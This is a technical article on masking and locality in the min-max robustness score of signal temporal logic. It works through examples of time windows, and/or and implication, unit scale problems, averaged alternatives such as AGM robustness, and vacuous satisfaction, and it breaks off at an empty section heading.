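# Masking in the min-max robustness score of signal temporal logic

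## Signal temporal logic, its min-max score and the critical time

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that vary over time, for example that a car's speed must stay at or below 120 throughout the first 20 seconds of a test. Engineers use it to check recordings and simulations of cars, robots and aircraft, to search for inputs that make a system fail, and to compute or train behaviour that succeeds. Besides a verdict of true or false, STL assigns each recording a number, its robustness, which measures by how much the recording meets or breaks the requirement. The standard robustness score combines elementary margins using only minimum and maximum, so one margin at one instant sets its value, and the rest of the recording can change considerably without affecting it. Masking is the part of this effect that concerns the formula. When one part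 of a requirement sets the score, the other parts contribute nothing to it.

Signal temporal logic (STL) grew out of the temporal logic that Amir Pnueli brought into systems design, which treats time as a sequence of steps and each elementary statement as true or false at each step. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced STL for real-valued signals in continuous time. It keeps the time-bounded operators of an earlier real-time logic but replaces the true-or-false statements with numerical inequalities. STL has since spread well beyond vehicles and machines. Chen, Giustini and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning*, learn STL formulas that link a mobile network's latency and throughput to its users' experience, and score those formulas with the same minima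 and maxima.

### Signals, predicates and operators

A signal is one or more quantities recorded over time, such as a car's speed, its engine rpm and its distance from the car ahead. A predicate is an elementary condition on the signal at one instant, written h(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) is the signal's value at time t and h is a function of that value. For example, "speed is at most 120" becomes 120 − speed(t) ≥ 0. The left side is the margin, which is +7 at a speed of 113 and −4 at a speed of 124.

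Six operators turn predicates into requirements on a stretch of signal.

- Always: at every moment of the first 20 seconds, the speed is at most 120.
- Eventually: at some moment in the first 10 seconds, the speed is at least 100.
- Until: the gap to the car ahead stays at 5 metres or more until it reaches 40 metres, which happens within 10 seconds.
- And: the coolant is at most 110 °C and the oil is at most 130 °C.
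- Or: the speed is at most 30, or the gap to the car ahead is at least 20 metres.
- Not: it is not the case that the speed is at most 5 (the car is moving faster than a crawl).

The times in a window are relative to the instant at which its operator applies. The outermost operator normally applies at time 0, and an operator nested inside another applies at every instant of the outer window. For example, "always during the first minute, eventually within 5 seconds, the speed is at most 50" means that the car may not stay above 50 for more than 5 seconds at a stretch.

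The usual grammar of STL contains only the constant "true", predicates, "not", "and" and "until". The other operators are abbreviations. "A or B" stands for "not (not A and not B)", "eventually A" for "true until A", "always A" for "not eventually not A", and "if A then B" for "(not A) or B".

### The min-max score

A pass/fail verdict treats a narrow pass and a comfortable one alike. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) describe two signals that both meet the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units". One meets it so narrowly that a little bounded noise makes it fail.

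Their measure of the difference, the robustness degree, is the distance from a signal to the nearest signal with the opposite verdict, where distance is the largest gap between two signals at any instant. Computing it directly would require the whole set of signals that satisfy the formula, which is rarely available. Fainekos and Pappas therefore gave a recursion that starts from the margins and works outwards through the formula, replacing "and" with minimum and "or" with maximum. They wrote it for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, and used the signed distance from the current value to the edge of the permitted set as the margin. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, adapted the recursion to STL. They used the value of h itself as the margin and called the result space robustness to distinguish it from their new measure,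 time robustness, which concerns events that come too early or too late.

Write ρ(φ, t) for the score of a formula φ evaluated from time t. The score of the whole signal is ρ(φ, 0).

| Formula, from time t | Score |
|---|---|
| predicate h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | min( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) ) |
| φ or ψ | max( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) ) |
| always φ, in the window [a, b] | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b |
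| eventually φ, in the window [a, b] | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ until ψ, in the window [a, b] | the maximum, over t′ from t+a to t+b, of min( ρ(ψ, t′), the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) over t″ from t to t′ ) |

Definitions of "until" differ on whether φ must also hold at the two ends of the interval from t to t′. Fainekos and Pappas exclude both ends, and Donzé and Maler exclude only the later one. The choice matters only when the smallest margin falls exactly at one of the ends.

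*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) applies the rule for a single "always" to a simulated car with an automatic transmission, which starts from rest and must keep its speed at or below 120 for 20 seconds. The score is 120 minus the top speed in that window. In one run, the throttle was fully open at first and closed later; the speed peaked at about 119.6 in the window, and the score was 0.42. With the throttle open throughout, the speed reached 120.2 and the score was −0.21. The car in the first run also exceeded 120, but this happened shortly after the 20 seconds ended, so it did not affect the score.

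The score for "until" takes more steps to compute. Suppose the gap to the car ahead is 12, 9, 30 and 46 metres at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and the requirement is again that the gap be at least 5 metres until it is at least 40. The margins of "at least 5" are 7, 4, 25 and 41, and those of "at least 40" are −28, −31, −10 and 6. Each instant is a candidate for the moment at which the gap reaches 40 metres. Its value is the smaller of the "at least 40" margin at that instant and the smallest "at least 5" margin up to then. The four values are −28, −31, −10 and 4, and the score is the largest, 4. This is the "at least 5" margin at 1 second, when the cars were closest.

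### What the sign and the size of the score guarantee

A signal satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. This property is called soundness, and Fainekos and Pappas prove it by induction on the structure of the formula. A score of zero does not determine whether the signal satisfies the formula. For example, at a speed of exactly 120, "speed is at most 120" and its negation both have margin 0, but only the first is true.

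When the margins are distances, the size of the score also gives a guarantee. Fainekos and Pappas show that if a signal has score ε, positive or negative, any other signal that stays closer than |ε| to it at every instant has the same verdict. Such a change is called a uniform disturbance, and it may push the signal by up to a fixed amount at every instant, in whichever direction does most harm. A car that meets its speed limit with a score of 3 km/h still meets it if a tailwind adds 2.9 km/h for the entire drive. One simulation can therefore stand for many. If an engineer knows that disturbances move a system at most δ from its nominal course, a nominal score above δ means that every disturbed run also satisfies the formula.

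Without that condition on the margins, the guarantee is weaker. Donzé and Maler's version of the theorem bounds changes in the values of the predicates and leaves the user to work out what this means for the signal. One of their examples has the predicate x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 ≥ 0. A shift of 0.2 in both x₁ and x₂ can change its value by 0.6, so a score of 0.6 protects only against shifts smaller than 0.2. Rescaling a predicate also changes the score. The condition 2 × (120 − speed) ≥ 0 is equivalent to "speed is at most 120", but it doubles the score without making the car any safer. A high score also doesn't ensure much tolerance to delay. A brief burst of speed just before a deadline can earn a large score for "eventually", but a slight delay can push the burst past the deadline.

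The score can also understate how much disturbance a signal tolerates. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal stays at 0 and its value must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Each range leaves a margin of 1, so the score is 1. But together the ranges cover everything from −2 to 2, so the signal still meets the requirement under any disturbance smaller than 2. Every signal satisfies "always at least 0 or at most 0", yet this one scores 0 on it. Such gaps come from "or", "eventually" and "until". For a satisfied formula whose only operators are "and" and "always", applied to predicates or their negations, Fainekos and Pappas prove that the score equals the true tolerance. The corresponding result holds for violated formulas made of "or" and "eventually".

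### The critical time

The minimum or maximum of several numbers is one of those numbers, and "not" changes only the sign. The recursion never adds margins, averages them or trades one off against another. However deeply the operators nest, the score is therefore the margin of one predicate at one instant, with its sign reversed if the predicate sits under an odd number of "nots".

This rule has a few minor exceptions. The constant "true" scores plus infinity. When a recording ends before the window of an "until" begins, there is no instant to maximise over, and *ScanSTL* (2026), a method for computing scores in parallel, returns minus infinity. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user fill the missing stretch by extending the last recorded value or inserting a large negative number, so the score may come from the filling. In continuous time, a signal that jumps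 can approach its smallest margin without reaching it, which cannot happen with a finite list of samples.

In all ordinary cases some instant supplies the score, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call it the critical time. They compute it with a recursion that runs alongside the one for the score:

- For a predicate evaluated at time t, the critical time is t.
- For "not φ", it is the critical time of φ.
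- For "φ and ψ", it is the critical time of whichever part has the lower score. If the scores are equal, φ counts, because it comes first.
- For "always φ", take the instant t* in the window at which φ has its lowest score, then the critical time of φ evaluated from t*. For "eventually φ", take the instant with the highest score instead. If several instants tie, their implementation picks the earliest.
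- For "φ until ψ", take the instant t** in the window that gives the maximum in the table above, and then the instant t* between t and t** at which φ has its lowest score. If the score of φ at t* is no higher than that of ψ at t**, the answer is the critical time of φ from t*; otherwise it is that of ψ from t**.

Since "or" abbreviates a formula with "not" and "and", its critical time comes from the part with the higher score, or from φ if the scores are equal. In the two-car example, t** is 3 seconds and t* is 1 second. The scores at these times are 6 and 4, so the critical time is 1 second.

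The second half of the rule for "always" and "eventually", which continues from t* into the inner formula, matters when operators are nested. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show this with the requirement "always within 10 seconds, eventually within 1 to 3 seconds, x is at least 0". The score of the inner "eventually" at each time t from 0 to 10 is the highest value of x between t+1 and t+3. In their example the lowest inner score is at t = 2, so the outer operator selects 2 seconds. But that score depends on x between 3 and 5 seconds, where the signal dips. Its highest value there is 0.6, at 3 seconds, so the critical time is 3 seconds.

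To confirm this, they lowered the signal slightly at t = 3, and the score fell from 0.6 to 0.54. Lowering it at t = 2 instead would not have changed the score. Every inner window that contains t = 2 also contains t = 3, where x would still be 0.6, so none of those windows could score below 0.6.

When several moments tie for the score, the critical time identifies only one of them. Suppose a car's speed peaks at 119 at 4 seconds and again at 12 seconds, under a limit of 120. The score is 1 and the critical time is 4. A little more speed at 4 seconds lowers the score, but a little less leaves it at 1 because of the peak at 12 seconds. In a formula with several predicates, the critical time also does not identify the predicate whose margin became the score, although the recursion passes through that predicate. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues concede that a tester, who controls only a system's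 inputs, can seldom adjust its output at one chosen instant. They propose using the critical time in the search for counterexamples, to choose which moment of a simulated run to work on.

### Locality and masking

The score equals one margin, and this has two consequences that *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) lists as separate faults when the score is used as an optimisation objective. Locality means that the signal's value at a single time point determines the score. Masking means that the satisfaction of parts of the formula other than the one that sets the score does not contribute to it.

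Masking and locality can each occur without the other. "The speed is always at most 120" has one predicate and so nothing to mask, yet its score depends on the single moment of highest speed. Conversely, take the requirement on the two temperatures at one instant, with no time window. At 108 °C the coolant has a margin of 2 and at 90 °C the oil has a margin of 40, so the score is 2. The oil could heat up to 128 °C and the score would still be 2. The oil's margin is masked, but locality plays no part because the formula concerns only one instant. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020) gives the example of a conjunction whose parts all have margin 1, which gets the same score, 1, as a conjunction in which one part has margin 1 and all the others have margin 10. When "always" is applied to a conjunction, both effects occur, because one predicate at one instant determines the whole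 score.

The word "masking" has other uses in the same literature. In the software of Kapoor and colleagues, a mask is an array of ones and zeros that marks which samples fall inside an operator's time window. The program overwrites the other samples with a very large or very small number so that they don't affect the minimum or maximum. This lets it evaluate all starting times in parallel, which is much faster. The result is the ordinary min-max score, so using such a mask does not affect the kind of masking discussed here. *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*, by Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues, uses the word for unsafe signals that go undetected because an unsound score gives them a positive value. The min-max score is sound, so it cannot hide violations in this way.

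## Always and eventually: what the score ignores inside a time window

The score of "always" is the smallest margin in its time window, and the score of "eventually" is the largest. Neither score depends on how often the signal came near that margin, how long it stayed there, or what it did the rest of the time.

Under the earlier requirement that a car's speed be at most 120 for 20 seconds, a car that cruises at 90 and touches 119 for an instant while overtaking scores 1. So does a car that drives at 119 the whole time. The overtaking car would still score 1 if it cruised at 60 or 115 instead of 90. The score also ignores how long a breach lasts. A car that touches 130 once scores −10, and so does a car that drives at 130 for all 20 seconds.

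Now suppose the speed must be at least 100 at some moment in the first 10 seconds. A car that reaches 105 at 4 seconds and drops back to 60 scores 5, and so does a car that reaches 105 at 4 seconds and holds it until the window ends. If a car never gets to 100, only its highest speed in the window counts, so a car that peaks at 98 scores −2 whether it holds that speed for an instant or for nine seconds.

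These ties are correct, because "eventually" requires only one good moment and both cars have one. An engineer who needs the car to hold its speed can write a formula with a dwell time. But engineers also use the score to rank signals that all pass, and for that purpose it seems odd that a brief spike in speed ranks the same as a long stretch at that speed.

### A score that averages over the window

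In *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019) proposed arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness, which breaks these ties by replacing the minimum and maximum with averages over all the samples in the window. It requires signals rescaled to between −1 and 1. For a window of N samples with margins m₁ to m_N, the definition has four cases.

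| Operator | Case | AGM score |
|---|---|---|
| always | every margin is positive | the N-th root of (1 + m₁)(1 + m₂)…(1 + m_N), minus 1 |
| always | some margin is zero or negative | the sum of the negative margins, divided by N |
| eventually | some margin is positive | the sum of the positive margins, divided by N |
| eventually | no margin is positive | 1 minus the N-th root of (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)…(1 − m_N) |

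If the operator applies to a longer formula instead of a predicate, that formula's AGM scores at each instant replace the margins. The min-max score is positive whenever the AGM score is positive, and negative whenever the AGM score is negative. Averaging can therefore change the order among signals that pass and among signals that fail, but it never turns a failure into a pass.

To compare the two scores, Mehdipour and colleagues drew three signals for each operator. "Eventually" required a value above 0.5 in at least one of four samples, and "always" required it in every one of five samples. The table lists margins that reproduce their published scores.

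| Requirement | Margins in the window | Min-max | AGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| eventually above 0.5 | 0.5 at all four samples | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| eventually above 0.5 | 0.5 at two samples, none positive elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| eventually above 0.5 | 0.5 at one sample, none positive elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| always above 0.5 | 0.5 at all five samples | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| always above 0.5 | 0.5 at four samples, 0.1 at one | 0.1 | 0.41 |
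| always above 0.5 | 0.1 at all five samples | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The value 0.41 comes from the geometric mean. Four factors of 1.5 and one of 1.1 multiply to 5.569. The fifth root of their product is 1.410, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.41. The "eventually" scores are averages, so 0.5 at one sample out of four gives 0.125.

The formal definition in the paper also halves every margin, because two values between −1 and 1 can differ by as much as 2. The published comparison leaves out the halving. With it, the 0.41 would be about 0.21 and the ranking would be the same.

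In their paper on continuous time, Mehdipour and colleagues explain why the two operators need different means. An arithmetic mean suits "eventually", where one good moment is enough, because a single large value can raise it, while "always" needs every moment to be good, so it suits a geometric mean, which is sensitive to unevenness. This sensitivity is slight, because adding 1 to each margin before multiplying makes the factors nearly equal. For example, the arithmetic mean of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 is 0.42, only 0.01 above the AGM score.

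Mehdipour and colleagues interpret their "eventually", which averages over the window, as calling for the greatest satisfaction "as early as possible and for as long as possible". A longer stay does raise the score, but an earlier arrival raises it only if the signal then stays, because a spike at the start of the window and an equal spike at the end have the same average. A later deadline makes an "eventually" easier to satisfy but can lower its AGM score. The spike that scores 0.125 over four samples scores 0.0625 if the window grows to eight and the signal never succeeds again. The min-max score of an "eventually" never falls when its window grows.

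### Why the ties are correct against a uniform disturbance

*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes min-max scores as the most commonly used in testing and monitoring. The main argument for them is the guarantee that Fainekos and Pappas proved for uniform disturbances, which may push every sample in the harmful direction at once.

Signals with the same min-max score are equally safe against a disturbance of this kind. For example, two signals each score 0.1 on an "always" requirement over five samples. The first has a margin of 0.1 at the fifth sample and much larger margins at the other four, while the second has a margin of 0.1 at every sample. A disturbance slightly above 0.1 breaks the requirement for both signals, since one failing sample is enough, and both survive the same smaller disturbances. Having five weak samples doesn't make the second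 signal more fragile, because the disturbance reaches the weakest sample in either case.

The three "eventually" signals are equally safe too, and a long stay above the limit adds no protection. A downward push slightly above 0.5 brings both the spike and all four samples of the long stay below the limit, because it acts on every sample. Any smaller push leaves each signal with at least one sample above the limit. The tie is therefore correct here, and the differences between the AGM scores of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 do not reflect differences in tolerance.

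Mehdipour and colleagues claim that their score gives a better margin under disturbance, and they support this with a disturbance at a single instant. They raise the limit to 0.9 and compare a signal that exceeds it by 0.1 at one sample with a signal that exceeds it by 0.1 at all four. Lowering that one sample by more than 0.1 makes the first signal fail, while the second still has three samples above the limit. Their claim is correct for this disturbance, but if the same disturbance acts on all four samples, both signals fail. Whether their score gives a better margin therefore depends on which disturbances the system will meet.

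### When random noise separates tied signals

Measurement noise seldom pushes every sample in the same direction at full strength. Suppose each sample has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the min-max score is 0.1, or two standard deviations. Noise then pushes a sample with a margin of 0.1 past the limit about 2.3% of the time. The table assumes that the remaining samples are too far from the limit for noise to change their outcome.

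| Requirement | Samples with margin 0.1 | Smallest uniform disturbance that breaks it | Chance of failure under independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | 1 | about 0.1 | 2.3% |
| always | 20 | about 0.1 | 37% |
| eventually | 1 | about 0.1 | 2.3% |
| eventually | 3 | about 0.1 | 0.001% |

An "always" with 20 exposed samples holds only if all 20 hold, which has probability 0.97725²⁰, or about 0.63, so it fails about 37% of the time. An "eventually" with three good samples fails only if all three fail, which has probability 0.02275³, or about 1 in 85,000. The two "always" signals that Mehdipour and colleagues compared with a min-max score of 0.1 would fail 2.3% and 11% of the time under this noise.

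Equal scores mislead in opposite directions for the two operators. An "always" with a score of 0.1 fails at least as often as its weakest sample does, so its risk is at least 2.3%, and every further exposed sample can raise it. For an "eventually" with the same score, the risk is at most 2.3%, because the formula fails no more often than its best sample does. Under this kind of noise, the min-max score makes a long drive near the speed limit look safer than it is and a long stay at the goal look riskier than it is.

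The size of the effect depends on how independent the disturbance is from one sample to the next. A miscalibrated sensor adds the same unknown offset to every sample. If that offset has a standard deviation of 0.05, all four rows of the table have a 2.3% chance of failure, so the ties are correct again even though the disturbance is random. Most physical disturbances fall between fully independent and fully shared. A gust of wind hardly changes over a fifth of a second, so 20 samples at 100 per second contain far fewer than 20 independent chances of failure.

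With independent noise, the margin that an "always" needs also grows with its window. At a standard deviation of 0.05, holding 99% of the time requires a margin of about 0.116 if one sample is at that margin and the rest are far above it, 0.164 if 20 samples are at it and 0.213 if 1,000 are. An engineer who knows the min-max score and the number of samples can still calculate an upper limit on the chance of failure by assuming that every sample has the smallest margin. This limit is loose when only one sample came close to failing.

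A noisy system produces a different signal on every run, so the verdict and score can vary between runs. *Data-Driven Verification under Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) treats the verdict as a random pass or fail and the score as a random number. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) points out that one signal's tolerance of perturbation does not automatically carry over to the probability of satisfaction. That probability stays stable under a small perturbation only if few runs are close to the boundary between passing and failing.

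If a disturbance never exceeds a known size, the min-max scores of the runs are enough to bound its effect on the pass rate. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 simulated runs score between −0.1 and 0.1. A disturbance that stays below 0.1 at every instant can change the verdict on at most those 30 runs, so the pass rate moves by no more than 3 percentage points. This kind of bound doesn't exist for Gaussian noise, which can exceed any margin.

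### What averaging hides

AGM robustness separates a brief close call from a long one, so it may be a better guide than the min-max score under random noise. In simulations with noise on the control inputs, Mehdipour and colleagues found that plans maximising AGM robustness failed less often than plans maximising a smooth approximation of the min-max score. But the AGM score is an average, so good samples can compensate for a bad one.

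A signal whose margin is 0.3 at all five samples has an AGM score of 0.3, because the average of equal margins is that margin. AGM robustness therefore ranks it below the "always" signal that scores 0.41, even though that signal's margin fell to 0.1. The min-max score ranks the steady signal higher, 0.3 against 0.1.

Min-max ranks the two signals correctly under both kinds of disturbance. A uniform disturbance of 0.2 makes the signal with the close call violate the requirement, while the steady signal still satisfies it with a margin of 0.1. Under independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the signal with the close call fails about 2.3% of the time, and the steady signal fails about 5 times in a billion. Averaging can distinguish two signals that min-max scores equally, but it ranks this pair in the wrong order.

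The reversal gets worse as the weak sample's margin shrinks. With a margin of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the signal fails about half the time under the same noise. Its AGM score drops only from 0.41 to 0.38, still above the steady signal's 0.3, while its min-max score drops to 0.001.

Lowering the weak margin from 0.001 to 0 makes the AGM score fall from 0.38 to 0, because the formula switches to its other case. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (Uzun, Elango and colleagues, 2024) criticises this switch because it makes the score non-smooth. It also means someone watching the AGM score gets almost no warning before a failure.

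A perturbation smaller than the AGM score can change the verdict. The 0.41 signal fails after a push of 0.2 at its weak sample, although Mehdipour and colleagues write that any perturbation up to the AGM score leaves the verdict unchanged. Their statement is true for a passing "eventually" on a single predicate, because the average of the positive margins cannot exceed the largest one. In general, the AGM score of an "always" is never below the min-max score, and that of an "eventually" is never above it. *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023), which covers a related language for tasks in time windows, describes the min-max score as possibly "very pessimistic" and its own AGM variant as more optimistic. That description fits "always", where the more optimistic score can hide a near miss, but for "eventually" the averaged score is the more pessimistic one.

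Other averages give the weak sample more weight. Apart from a small smoothing constant, Uzun and colleagues score a passing "always" with the geometric mean of the margins, without adding 1. For the signal with four margins of 0.5 and one of 0.1, this gives 0.36. If the weak margin shrinks to 0.001, the score drops to 0.14, and it falls continuously to 0 as the margin does. But 0.36 is still above 0.3, so the reversal remains.

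The geometric mean is one of the power means, a family whose order sets how strongly small values count. Order 1 is the arithmetic mean, order 0 the geometric mean and order −1 the harmonic mean, and the power mean approaches the minimum as the order goes to minus infinity. The harmonic mean of the same five margins is 0.28, so it correctly ranks the steady signal first. But this improvement depends on the window being short. With 100 samples at 0.5 and one at 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.48, and the signal with the close call ranks first again.

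Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2025), in *Generalized Mean Robustness for Signal Temporal Logic*, turned their score into a family of this kind with adjustable orders. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) report in *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* that Mehdipour and colleagues note that the limiting orders, which depend only on the most critical time or subformula, are useful for monitoring or control in safety-critical applications. Damera and colleagues also warn that a controller that keeps an averaging-order score above 0.02 ensures that the requirement holds, but not that the smallest margin is at least 0.02.

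Damera and colleagues use a score called sparsemax robustness, which never exceeds the min-max score. For "always", it uses only the margins within a chosen distance of the smallest, and it subtracts more when several of them lie close together. With that distance set to 0.1, the signal with one close call scores 0.10, the signal with a margin of 0.1 at all five samples scores 0.06, and the steady signal with a margin of 0.3 scores 0.26. Higher scores go with lower chances of failure under independent noise, which are 2.3%, 11% and about 5 in a billion respectively. For "eventually", a signal with a margin of 0.5 at one of four samples scores 0.46, and one with that margin at all four scores 0.5. Sparsemax robustness separates signals tied on the min-max score by at most half the chosen distance, so it doesn't estimate how much the risk grows with each exposed sample.

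## And, or and implication: when one requirement hides another

"And" takes the minimum of the scores of a formula's parts, as "always" does over a time window, and "or" takes the maximum, as "eventually" does. The samples in a window usually measure one quantity, but the parts of a formula can concern different quantities, such as position and battery level. "And" then takes the minimum of numbers in different units, and the choice of units can decide which part sets the score.

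### Two requirements joined by "and"

Mehdipour and colleagues describe a robot with a position between 0 and 10 and a battery level between 0 and 100. Its position must be above 5 and its battery above 30. At position 6 with a battery level of 80, the margins are 1 and 50, so the score is 1. At that position, the score is 1 for every battery level from 31 to 100, so a robot with a full battery scores the same as one whose battery is a single point above the limit.

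Much of this is due to the ranges of the two margins. The position margin never exceeds 5, so a battery level of 35 or more has no effect on the score, wherever the robot is. When both parts fail, the battery can hide the position instead. The position margin never falls below −5, so at a battery level of 20 the score is −10 at every position.

The guarantee against uniform disturbances still holds, but only for shifts of less than 1 in either quantity. A battery at 80 could lose almost 50 points and still meet its requirement, but a single number cannot express both tolerances.

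Masking also occurs between quantities on the same scale. *LogSTOP* (Khare, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for ranking videos by how well they match a query such as "a car and a pedestrian". An object detector gives each frame a confidence between 0 and 1 for each kind of object, and a confidence above 0.5 counts as a detection. In one example, the first video has confidences of 0.9 for the car and 0.6 for the pedestrian, and the second has 0.6 for both. The paper uses logarithms, so the min-max score of both videos is log 0.6 − log 0.5, or about 0.18. A search engine that used the min-max score could not rank the first video above the second, although the first is the better match.

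The minimum inside "until" causes a similar tie. Suppose the query is "a car until a pedestrian" and the car's confidence is 0.6 in each of three frames. The pedestrian's confidence is 0.4 in the first two frames and either 0.6 or 0.9 in the third. The min-max score is 0.6 in both cases, because the car's confidence caps it.

These ties are correct when the score measures tolerance to a uniform disturbance, as they were for time windows. But a search engine has to rank matches, and tolerance to the worst disturbance doesn't help much with that.

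LogSTOP adds the logarithms of the two confidences, which amounts to multiplying the confidences. The first video gets 0.54 and the second 0.36. If the confidences were true probabilities of independent events, the product would be the probability that both objects are present, though Khare and colleagues concede that real videos rarely meet these conditions. The product also shrinks with each part added to a formula. A car detected at 0.9 in each of six frames gives 0.53 for "always a car", but a seventh frame at 0.9 lowers it to 0.48, below the 0.5 threshold. Khare and colleagues therefore lower the threshold for longer videos.

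Averaging can also separate conjunctions that min-max scores equally. Min-max gives 0.2 to a conjunction whose parts score 0.2 and 1, and also to one whose parts both score 0.2. The arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) score gives the first 0.55 and the second 0.2. The minimum lacks shadow-lifting, the property that improving any one part of a conjunction raises its score. This property matters when the score is used as a training reward.

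### "Or" and the scale problem

With "or", the larger margin hides the smaller. In another comparison by Mehdipour and colleagues, a disjunction whose parts score 1 and 0.2 gets a min-max score of 1, the same as one whose parts both score 1. Their AGM scores are 0.6 and 1, respectively. The min-max tie is easier to defend here than for "and", because only one of the two alternatives has to hold. A second good alternative adds protection only if a disturbance could make one fail without the other.

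The more serious difficulty arises when the two alternatives have different units. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) gives the example of a car that, for 30 seconds, must be moving faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine turns faster than 4000 rpm. Since "if A then B" means "(not A) or B", the score at each instant is the larger of 4000 − rpm and speed − 20. Because the requirement must always hold during the 30 seconds, its overall score is the smallest of these values over that time.

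At one instant of an example drive, the engine turns at 3990 rpm and the car is stationary, so the requirement doesn't yet apply. At another, the engine turns at 4500 rpm and the car travels at 60 km/h, so the requirement applies and the car meets it with 40 km/h to spare. The table gives the margins and scores at both instants, first with engine speed in revolutions per minute and then in revolutions per hour (rph).

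| Instant | Unit of engine speed | Margin of "engine speed at most the threshold" | Margin of "speed above 20" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3990 rpm, 0 km/h | rpm | 10 | −20 | 10 |
| 4500 rpm, 60 km/h | rpm | −500 | 40 | 40 |
| 3990 rpm, 0 km/h | rph | 600 | −20 | 600 |
| 4500 rpm, 60 km/h | rph | −30,000 | 40 | 40 |

If engine speed is measured in revolutions per hour, the threshold is 240,000 and every engine margin is 60 times as large. The first instant, which passes by only 0.25% of the threshold, now scores 600, higher than the comfortable pass, which scores 40. The car's behaviour, the requirement and the verdicts are the same in both units.

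The unit also changes the score of a whole drive. If every other instant scores above 40, the drive scores 10 in rpm and 40 in rph. Switching to rph moves the critical time from the first instant to the second, and the score then comes from the vehicle speed margin instead of the engine speed margin. An engineer looking for the drive's weakest moment would get a different answer depending on the unit in the log file.

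Zhang and colleagues use the term "scale problem" for masking caused by combining margins in different units. In the search for counterexamples, their main interest, they avoid it by working on one part of the formula at a time. They report that most requirements in industrial practice have the form "whenever this trigger occurs, that response follows", so the "or" hidden in an implication matters more than the rarity of "or" in everyday phrasing suggests. They also point out that other fixed operators, such as adding the two margins for "or", do not solve the problem, because a margin in the thousands dominates a sum as easily as it dominates a maximum.

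The choice of units can affect which part sets the score at an instant only when both parts hold or both fail. If exactly one part holds, "or" takes its margin and "and" takes the margin of the failing part, whatever the units. At each instant in the table, exactly one part holds, so changing the unit altered the size of a score but not which part set it. At 3000 rpm and 60 km/h both parts hold, with margins of 1000 and 40, so the score under "or" is 1000 and would stay 1000 if the car slowed to a standstill. At 4500 rpm and 5 km/h both fail, with margins of −500 and −15, so the score is −15. With engine speed in thousands of rpm, the margins would be −0.5 and −15, and the score would be −0.5 however slowly the car was moving.

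Yes/no signals are an extreme case because their margins can take only two values. Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues (2019), in *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic*, studied a controller for the air supply of a hydrogen fuel cell in a car. One requirement was that the system's response must be at least a reference value whenever a check flag is on. When they varied the controller's parameters, every run that passed scored 0.5 and every run that failed scored −0.5, because the flag's margin determined the score. Their map of scores therefore showed only which runs passed and which failed. Even a response far below its reference scores −0.5, because switching off the flag would be a smaller change than correcting the response.

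*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) concerns a related logic and makes the general point.

 

When the alternatives in an "or" have different physical units, the maximum compares incompatible quantities, and the result has no direct physical meaning. That paper attributes this limitation to the standard STL score.

### Vacuous satisfaction

An "if A then B" requirement also holds when A never occurs, which is called vacuous satisfaction. A stationary car that idles at 1000 rpm for 30 seconds meets the engine requirement with a score of 3000, because the engine never exceeds 4000 rpm. A drive that reaches 4500 rpm at 60 km/h does test the requirement, but it can score at most 40.

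The idling car scores so high because the maximum selects the margin of "not A", which measures how far the trigger was from occurring. The score correctly measures robustness to disturbances, since the engine would have to turn 3000 rpm faster before the car could break the requirement. But the trigger never occurred, so the score gives no information about how the car responds to it.

The problem is older than STL and also arises in model checking, where a program examines every possible behaviour of a system's model. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes antecedent failure, in which "always, if p then q" holds only because p cannot occur anywhere in the model. One test replaces q with "false". If "always, if p then false" fails, p does occur somewhere, so the original formula did not hold only because p never occurs. For a single recording in which the trigger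 is an engine speed above 4000 rpm, the equivalent test is to score "the engine speed is always at most 4000 rpm". A positive score means that the trigger never occurred.

This test concerns the whole recording, but the trigger's margin can also set the score of a drive that does test the requirement. In the drive scored in rpm above, the score of 10 comes from when the car was stationary at 3990 rpm and the trigger had not occurred. The one instant that tested the response had a margin of 40. Moments without a trigger can therefore make a good response look weak, and a recording with no trigger at all can score highly without testing the response.

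### Separating inputs from outputs

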